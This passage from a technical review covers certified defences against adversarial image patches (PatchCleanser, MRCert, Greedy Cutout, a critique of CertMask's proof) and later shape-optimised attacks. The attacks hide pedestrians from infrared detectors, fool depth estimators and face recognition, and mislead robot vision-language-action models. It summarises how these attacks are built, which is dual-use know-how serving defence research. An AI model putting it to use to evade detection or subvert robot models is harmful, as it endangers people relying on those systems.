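Unlike band voting, PatchCleanser can't certify the label of a picture that already contains an adversarial patch. Without the true label, the natural test is whether every two-mask prediction matches the network's prediction for the unmasked picture. If the patch makes the unmasked prediction wrong, the mask that hides the patch restores the right one. The two predictions then disagree, so the test fails even when the defence returns the right label.

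MRCert, the 2026 defence by Zhou and colleagues, uses different tests for clean and attacked pictures. It first compares the unmasked prediction with the predictions under all pairs of masks. If these predictions disagree, it looks for one mask whose label stays the same when any further pair of masks is added. Such a mask has probably hidden the patch, so the defence returns its label. To certify that label, it adds one more mask, because the proof has to cover a second patch in addition to the one already there.

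A clean picture is guaranteed to pass this test after an attack only if the network labels it correctly under every combination of four masks. On ImageNet, only 35.1% of images meet this condition for patches 16 pixels wide, which cover about 0.5% of the picture. Zhou and colleagues also assume a square patch, so the certificate covers a deformed patch only if it fits inside that square.

### Training on the worst masks

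All of these methods need a network whose prediction stays the same when part of the picture is missing. PatchCleanser encourages this by hiding two random 128×128 squares in each training picture. But certification depends on the worst pair of masks, and random squares will often leave the object easy to recognise.

In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained on the masks that caused the largest loss. Finding the worst pair of masks exactly would take 666 passes for every training picture. Their method, Greedy Cutout, takes 71 passes because it finds the worst single mask first, then the worst second mask to add to it.

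A faster version tries only 26 masks. In each round, it first tries nine masks of 100×100 pixels, then the four smaller 69×69 masks that together completely cover the worst of those nine.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for ViT-B with 36 masks. Saha and colleagues retrained the PatchCleanser baseline themselves:

| Training | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
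| PatchCleanser's random squares | 65.2% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 83.1–83.4% |
| Random masks from the certification sets | 64.0% | 60.5% | 58.3% | 83.3–83.4% |
| Greedy Cutout | 65.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 82.0% |

The gain comes from choosing difficult masks, because using masks of the right size doesn't help by itself, as the second row shows. The gain is largest for 3% patches, probably because the 69-pixel and 100-pixel training masks are the sizes that PatchCleanser's formula gives for a 39×39 patch.

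With the training used by Saha and colleagues, certified accuracy falls by only 0.8 points when the patch grows from 2% to 3% of the image, compared with 3.1 points for the baseline. A defender worried about deformed patches can therefore assume a 39-pixel square instead of a 32-pixel one and lose little certified accuracy. The larger square would cover the 37-pixel circle from which DAPatch starts at the 2% limit, though not the average white outline it ends with. The threat model is still a single square, and the training doesn't change what happens when a patch extends beyond it.

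On some datasets, masking defences certify very few images unless the classifier is trained with masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 certified 4.8% of German traffic signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training on masked signs raised this to 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The same training raised a smaller network's certified accuracy from 1.7% to 53.5%. The test used 2,000 signs and one training run per network, but gains of more than 50 points are far too large to be chance.

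### CertMask and the missing step in its proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published figure, with 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, and claims to need only one round of masking. It places the masks so that at least k of them cover each possible patch, with k = 6 in the main tests. If all predictions agree, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns a class that receives exactly k votes, or the most common class if no class does.

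The k masks that hide the patch are supposed to produce votes for the right class, so a group of k votes should identify it. The paper's four theorems concern when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed. None of them proves that the voting rule returns the right label, and it can return a wrong one.

Suppose the network predicts "cat" under six masks and "dog" under all the others. The picture could show a cat, with those six masks covering the patch and the attacker controlling the other predictions. It could also show a dog, with six of the other masks covering the patch and the attacker having changed the first six predictions to "cat". Both cases are possible even if the network labels the clean pictures correctly under every mask. CertMask returns "cat" in either case, so it is wrong about the dog.

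The two pictures produce identical votes, so any rule that uses only the votes must be wrong about one of them. PatchCleanser can distinguish them because it adds second masks to the masked copies classified as "cat". For the dog picture, one of these second masks hides the patch and restores the correct classification.

The rule also depends on exactly six masks covering the patch, and CertMask's grid doesn't ensure this. For a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, the masks start 5⅓ pixels apart horizontally and 8 pixels apart vertically. A patch whose edges line up with the grid fits inside four masks horizontally and three vertically, so 12 masks cover it. If the predictions from all the other masks are the same wrong class, no class has exactly six votes, and the defence returns the majority class, which is wrong.

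Single masks can prove only detection. Lyu and colleagues don't spell out their certification test, but their results appear to be the share of images that the network labels correctly under each mask applied on its own. Their 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports certified for detection with a similar network. Comparing their figure with PatchCleanser's 62.1% is therefore misleading, because PatchCleanser guarantees recovery. The claimed gain of 13.4 points may mostly reflect that detection is easier to certify than recovery.

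The claims about "optimal mask coverage" and speed also have problems. "Optimal" means the fewest masks that cover every patch position. Along one side of a 224-pixel image, Lyu and colleagues' theorem gives a minimum of 14 masks of width 48 for a 32-pixel patch, but PatchCleanser's construction needs only 12, which start 17 pixels apart except for the last. The theorem's minimum is too high because it doesn't include the constraint that the centre of a patch inside the image must be at least 16 pixels from the edge.

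Lyu and colleagues say that CertMask needs a number of passes proportional to the number of masks, n, while PatchCleanser needs n². But CertMask uses far more masks for its headline result. Its own formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176, compared with 36 for PatchCleanser, which usually stops after one pass per mask. Even certification with PatchCleanser takes only 666 pairs of masks, fewer than CertMask's 1,176 masks. Xiang and colleagues had already described a version of PatchCleanser whose passes grow in proportion to n, with the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy. The CertMask paper gives no running times.

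Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy of about 66.8% against a patch 130 pixels wide, which needs masks at least that wide. Yet in their test of mask sizes, 120-pixel masks already reduce certified accuracy to 62%. Repeating the same masks six times gives the same result as using them once, 78.6% against a 3% patch. Covering a patch several times adds nothing in this case, as expected, since identical masks produce identical predictions.

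Lyu and colleagues say that a patch may have any shape as long as its width and height do not exceed those of the assumed rectangle. This is true for the coverage theorems, which do not apply to a deformed patch that extends beyond the rectangle. The recovery guarantee is unproven even for a square patch.

### Accuracy and cost compared

The table shows results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet against a 2% patch. The last column gives the number of passes for an unattacked picture if all the masked predictions agree:

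| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, original | 83.9% | 62.1% | 36 |
| PatchCleanser, retrained by Saha and colleagues | 83.2% | 61.2% | 36 |
| Greedy Cutout, 9 masks | 81.2% | 58.7% | 9 |
| Greedy Cutout, 36 masks | 82.0% | 63.1% | 36 |
| CertMask, recovery not proven | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1,176 |

The two PatchCleanser rows differ by 0.9 points, although both use the same design and kind of training. Greedy Cutout's advantage at this patch size is either 1.0 or 1.9 points, depending on which row is the baseline. Lyu and colleagues quote 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy for Greedy Cutout, but these figures don't match the main results of Saha and colleagues.

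Greedy Cutout is more clearly useful for saving computation. With nine masks instead of 36, it certifies 58.7% of images, compared with 55.2% for PatchCleanser's own training.

Among these results, 63.1% is the highest certified accuracy for recovery with a complete proof. Progress at this patch size has therefore been slow since PatchCleanser, which *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls the state of the art for single-label image classifiers.

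## 2023 to 2026: later attacks that optimise shape

Since 2022, researchers who optimise a patch's outline have mostly turned from image classifiers to object detectors, depth estimators and face-recognition systems. Several attack infrared cameras. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed patches that hide a pedestrian from ordinary and thermal infrared cameras at the same time. They took the idea of optimising shape partly from DAPatch but rejected its centre-and-ray outlines.

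### Why shape matters to an infrared camera

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so a printed pattern hardly shows in its images. Insulating material shows up as a cold, nearly uniform area on a warm body. The attacker can choose the area's shape, size and position, but not its texture. The material is white and stands out against clothing, so its outline is also visible to an ordinary camera, and one shape can work against both cameras.

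Wei and colleagues find DAPatch's outlines too sharp and unnatural to reproduce easily in a physical patch. They also object that Chen and colleagues mainly attacked image classifiers and still had to optimise the texture to some extent. The texture objection is only partly fair, given the white-patch tests.

### Anchor points joined by splines

Wei and colleagues place anchor points around the outline and join them with a centripetal Catmull–Rom spline, a smooth curve that is built from short segments and passes through every anchor. Each segment's shape is determined by the two anchors at its ends and the next one on either side, and no single segment can form a loop or a sharp point.

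A DAPatch ray can only change length, while an anchor can also move sideways. But each anchor must stay within its own wedge around a centre, outside a small inner circle and inside the pedestrian's outer box. If straight lines joined the anchors, every ray from the centre would still cross the outline exactly once, as in single-anchor DAPatch. In practice, the new model therefore allows smoother edges but little more freedom to form hooks or rings.

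The attacker sees only the detectors' confidence scores and searches for good anchor positions by differential evolution, as in the earlier scratch attacks. The search starts with 30 candidate shapes and runs for up to 200 generations. For each camera, it measures

progress = (clean confidence − attacked confidence) / (clean confidence − threshold)

Progress reaches 1 when the confidence falls to the threshold below which the pedestrian counts as missed. The fitness of a shape is exp(λ · the smaller of the two progress values), so a shape can't score well by fooling only one camera. When Wei and colleagues added the two values instead, the success rate fell from 73.33% to 50.83%.

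They also report that the attack became much weaker when they raised λ from 2 to 3. This is odd, because the printed algorithm uses fitness only to rank and compare shapes, and λ doesn't change which of two shapes has the higher fitness. Either the program uses fitness in some other way or the results vary considerably between runs.

The test used 120 images in which the detectors had recognised the pedestrian with high confidence. With two patches per pedestrian, the attack fooled both cameras on 73.33% of images with the YOLOv3 detector and 69.17% with Faster R-CNN. When Wei and colleagues replaced the optimised shapes with circles, squares and other plain shapes of the same size in the same places, the average success rate was 5.23%. However, the search had chosen those places for the optimised shapes, and Wei and colleagues did not run a separate search for the plain shapes, as was also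 the case for the white patches in the DAPatch test.

The patches succeeded in 73.5% of frames in video of a real pedestrian facing the cameras from four metres away, but in 46.5% at an angle of 30°. A longer version of the paper, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), addresses this drop by simulating side views during the search and scoring each shape by the view in which it performs worst. It also lets the search move the patch's centre, which Wei and colleagues report strengthens the attack.

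### Depth estimation with one camera

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, search over plain shapes, which the infrared experiment did not do. They attack networks that estimate distances from a single camera image. A patch on a car is meant to make the car appear farther away or blend into the background.

The attack uses gradients to optimise the texture, position and shape together. A rectangle needs four numbers for its edges, a quadrilateral needs four more for their slopes, and a circle needs three for its centre and radius. For the circle, the program uses a hard mask and ignores the rounding when it computes gradients, as Chiang and colleagues did in their adaptive attack on watermarking.

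The table shows the average depth error on the car, with patches covering about 11% of its image:

| Patch shape | Car should appear farther away | Car should blend into the background |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 19.18 m | 9.54 m |
| Quadrilateral | 19.18 m | 11.66 m |
| Circle | 19.27 m | 11.67 m |

In the first task, a rectangle that kept its initial position and proportions caused an error of 16.53 metres. Optimising its position and proportions added 2.65 metres, and replacing the rectangle with a circle added only another 0.09 metres. Shape made more difference in the second task, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the quadrilateral's irregular outline. The circle did just as well when measured in metres, but the quadrilateral came closer to the intended depths on another measure. All three shapes are simple, so the experiment doesn't test whether a more intricate outline would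 help.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a spline outline with differential evolution, which caused an error of only 2.93 metres. This is weak evidence against splines, because the team first optimised a texture for the whole car and then searched for a piece to cut out of it, and that piece no longer worked well by itself. A method that treated every mask pixel as a separate variable caused an error of 14.31 metres, but it struggled to form one closed shape. In physical tests with a car seven metres away, the main attack caused errors of more than seven metres.

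### Invisible ink and face recognition

Near-infrared cameras record reflected infrared light, usually from their own lamps, so printed patterns can still fool them. An earlier attack on face recognition used patterned glasses, which are easy for people to notice. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, instead used a transparent ink that absorbs infrared light. The ink is nearly invisible to people but appears dark in the camera's images.

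The attack uses differential evolution to choose the shapes and positions of four ink patches. Each outline is a smooth curve joining eight points, each set by its distance from a centre. Apart from the curved edges, this is essentially DAPatch's representation of a centre and rays, although Xie and colleagues call it new.

They filmed a face turning in different directions and counted the frames in which each of four networks failed to recognise the person:

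| Network | Optimised ink | Patterned glasses | Randomly placed ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95.42% | 100.00% | 90.91% |
| LightCNN | 83.49% | 55.44% | 28.86% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80.05% | 22.54% | 13.89% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 70.82% | 78.74% | 50.28% |

Xie and colleagues report averages across the four networks of 82.46% for the optimised ink and 64.18% for the glasses. However, the glasses did better on two of the networks, and randomly placed ink worked almost as well as optimised ink on ResNeSt. Optimising the patches makes a very large difference only on LightCNN and LightCNN-DVG.

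In digital tests, optimising shape and position together succeeded 83.25% of the time on average. Optimised shapes at random positions succeeded about 17% of the time, which shows that a good shape also needs a suitable position. Plain shapes succeeded about 20% of the time, but they were tested only at positions chosen for other shapes, so the results don't show how well they could do at their own best positions.

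### Writing an outline as a Fourier series

Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, wanted an outline that could take almost any form and still be optimised with gradients. They treat the image plane as the complex plane, so a point with coordinates x and y becomes the number x + iy. The outline is then

F(t) = Σ c_k e^(ikt), for k from −K to K and t from 0 to 2π

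As t increases, F(t) moves around the outline and returns to its starting point, so the curve is closed. The coefficient c₀ sets the curve's position, and c₁ and c₋₁ together give an ellipse. The other coefficients add finer detail, and a larger K allows more of it.

Suppose c₁ is 18 and all other coefficients are zero. The outline is then a circle with a radius of 18 pixels, the same size as a circular patch covering 2% of a 224×224 image. Adding a single further coefficient of 4 changes it as follows:

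| Added coefficient | Outline | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Circle | 36 pixels | 36 pixels |
| c₋₁ = 4 | Ellipse | 44 pixels | 28 pixels |
| c₋₂ = 4 | Rounded triangle | 36 pixels | 39 pixels |
| c₃ = 4 | Peanut, 28 pixels tall at its waist | 44 pixels | 32 pixels |

For the triangle, the distance from the centre is |18 + 4e^(−3it)|, which rises to 22 and falls to 14 three times around the outline. In general, adding a small c_k to a circle produces |k − 1| bulges, so c₃ produces the twofold peanut and c₋₂ produces the threefold triangle. Wang and colleagues' suggestion that c₂ and c₋₂ give a twofold symmetry and c₃ and c₋₃ a threefold one is therefore not quite right.

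Changing one coefficient moves the whole outline, whereas changing a DAPatch ray moves only one corner. To prevent spiky shapes, Wang and colleagues penalise coefficients other than c₁ and c₋₁ when any one exceeds a quarter of |c₁| + |c₋₁|, or when together they exceed half of it. They count 51 parameters at K = 25, but each coefficient has a real and an imaginary part, so the attacker adjusts 102 numbers.

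### Turning the curve into pixels

For each pixel p, the program computes the winding number, which is how many times the curve goes around p:

W(p) = (1/2π) ∫ [(x − p_x)y′ − (y − p_y)x′] / [(x − p_x)² + (y − p_y)²] dt

Here x and y are the coordinates of F(t), and x′ and y′ are their rates of change. The integral adds up the angle through which a line from p to the curve turns as t runs from 0 to 2π. The line makes one full turn if p is inside a simple outline, so W is 1, but its turns cancel out if p is outside, so W is 0. If the curve crosses itself, W can take other values, such as 2 or −1, so the program takes the absolute value and caps it at 1.

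Like a hard mask, the exact winding number gives no useful gradient. The program replaces the integral with a sum over N points on the curve, which blurs the jump at the outline and so provides a gradient. With 100 points on the 18-pixel circle, W falls from 0.94 half a pixel inside the edge to 0.06 half a pixel outside, measured midway between two points. With more points, the edge becomes sharper and fewer pixels provide a gradient. N therefore has much the same effect as λ in DAPatch, and that attack was sensitive to λ. Neither this paper nor its infrared successor reports testing different values of N.

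### What the Fourier shapes achieved

Wang and colleagues began by testing classifiers on images of a single shape against a black background. They optimised one shape for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on seven networks. With K above 20, most networks assigned more than 96% of the shapes to the intended class, and Swin-B assigned about 90%. An outline alone can evidently determine a classifier's answer, at least when the image contains nothing else.

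Wang and colleagues then placed plain white shapes on people in photographs to hide them from a detector. In one example, YOLOv3's confidence fell to 15.9% with an optimised shape but stayed above 93% with a rectangle, ellipse, triangle or star of similar area. As in the other experiments, these comparison shapes were not optimised. They conclude that the outline matters more than the area it hides. On 140 images, the attack became stronger as K increased.

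Yong, Wang and colleagues published the infrared version in May 2026, in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*. They tested it on about 120 pedestrians whom the detector recognised with especially high confidence. They used K = 6, or 26 real numbers, and the finished patches covered 11.7% of the pedestrian's bounding box on average. Raising K from 3 to 6 increased the average drop in confidence from 0.32 to 0.72, but raising it further to 10 increased the drop only to 0.78.

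Yong and colleagues criticise earlier work for counting a pedestrian as hidden whenever the detector's confidence falls below a high threshold. When they re-ran the spline attack by Wei and colleagues on infrared images, it succeeded about 95% of the time with a threshold of 0.8 but only 10% with a threshold of 0.6. The Fourier attack did better than the spline, ray and pixel-grid attacks at every threshold.

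That comparison does not isolate the effect of the outline model. The Fourier attack used the detector's gradients, while the spline attack used only its scores. The ray attack ran for 500 steps per image and the Fourier attack for up to 1,000. The patches also differed in area, because the methods have no common way to set it.

For a physical test, Yong and colleagues filmed a person walking towards the camera with a patch made of insulating material. The table shows how often the detector missed the person at three confidence thresholds:

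| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

The attack works best when the person is far away and the detector's confidence threshold is high. Yong and colleagues did not repeat the walk with a plain patch of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from the outline.

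### Four ways to describe an outline

The published attacks differ in three practical respects:

| Outline model | Shapes it can draw | Use of gradients | Ease of manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rays (DAPatch, one anchor) | Star-shaped polygons | Yes, through a soft edge | Sharp notches are sensitive to cutting errors |
| Splines (Wei and colleagues) | Smooth outlines, nearly star-shaped under the limits on the anchors | No, the search uses only scores | Smooth edges are easy to cut |
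| Pixel grid | Any pattern the grid can show, including separate pieces | Yes | Pixels scatter unless a penalty holds them together |
| Fourier series | Any single closed outline, given enough coefficients | Yes, through the approximate winding number | Smooth at low K, harder to cut at high K |

Wei and colleagues' spline attack uses differential evolution, which needs no gradients, because they assumed that the attacker couldn't see inside the detectors. Yong and colleagues present the lack of gradients as a weakness of splines, but it comes from that choice of optimiser. The winding-number sum needs only points on a curve and the curve's direction at each point, so it would work for a spline too.

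The Fourier model's clearest advantage over rays is that it can draw hooks and other outlines that fold back on themselves. The experiments don't show how much this helps, because none compares the two models with the same optimiser, number of steps and patch area.

### Squares are still the default

Yong and colleagues note that most patch research still optimises the contents of a fixed, regular shape such as a square. One example is *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), which presents an attack on vision-language-action models (VLAs). These models control robots based on camera images and written instructions. Developers usually build a VLA by further training a public model that handles images and text. Pang and colleagues optimise their patch on this public model, without access to the robot's own model.

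The patch is a 50×50 square in a 224×224 image, or 5% of the image's area. The program rotates and skews the patch at random during optimisation, but never optimises its outline. In simulated tasks, the patch lowered the average success rate of one robot model, OpenVLA, from 68.75% to 33.2%, while a square of random noise lowered it to 48.98%. On π0.5, whose training had changed the public model much more than OpenVLA's had, the patch had little more effect than noise. The success rate was 93.6% with the patch and 94.6% with noise.

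A square makes sense for Pang and colleagues' attack because the same patch must work at any position in many different scenes. DAPatch computes a new outline for each photograph, and an outline fitted to one photograph would probably lose much of its advantage in another.

### No tests against certified defences

The papers on shape attacks by Zhao, Xie, Wang and Yong and their respective colleagues include no tests against a certified defence, and neither does the conference version of Wei and colleagues' paper. The only defences tested were simple image processing and retrained networks. Smoothing the image lowered the success rate of Wei and colleagues' attack from 73.33% to 64.17%, and adversarial training lowered it to 50.00%. Yong and colleagues found that training a detector on patches with plain shapes did not protect it well against Fourier shapes, but training it on Fourier shapes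 helped.

ECViT and PatchCleanser certify the predictions of image classifiers, so they don't directly apply to pedestrian detectors or depth estimators. Some of these attacks also use several patches at once, so a certificate for a single square may not cover them. Wei and colleagues put two patches on each pedestrian, and Xie and colleagues put four on each face.
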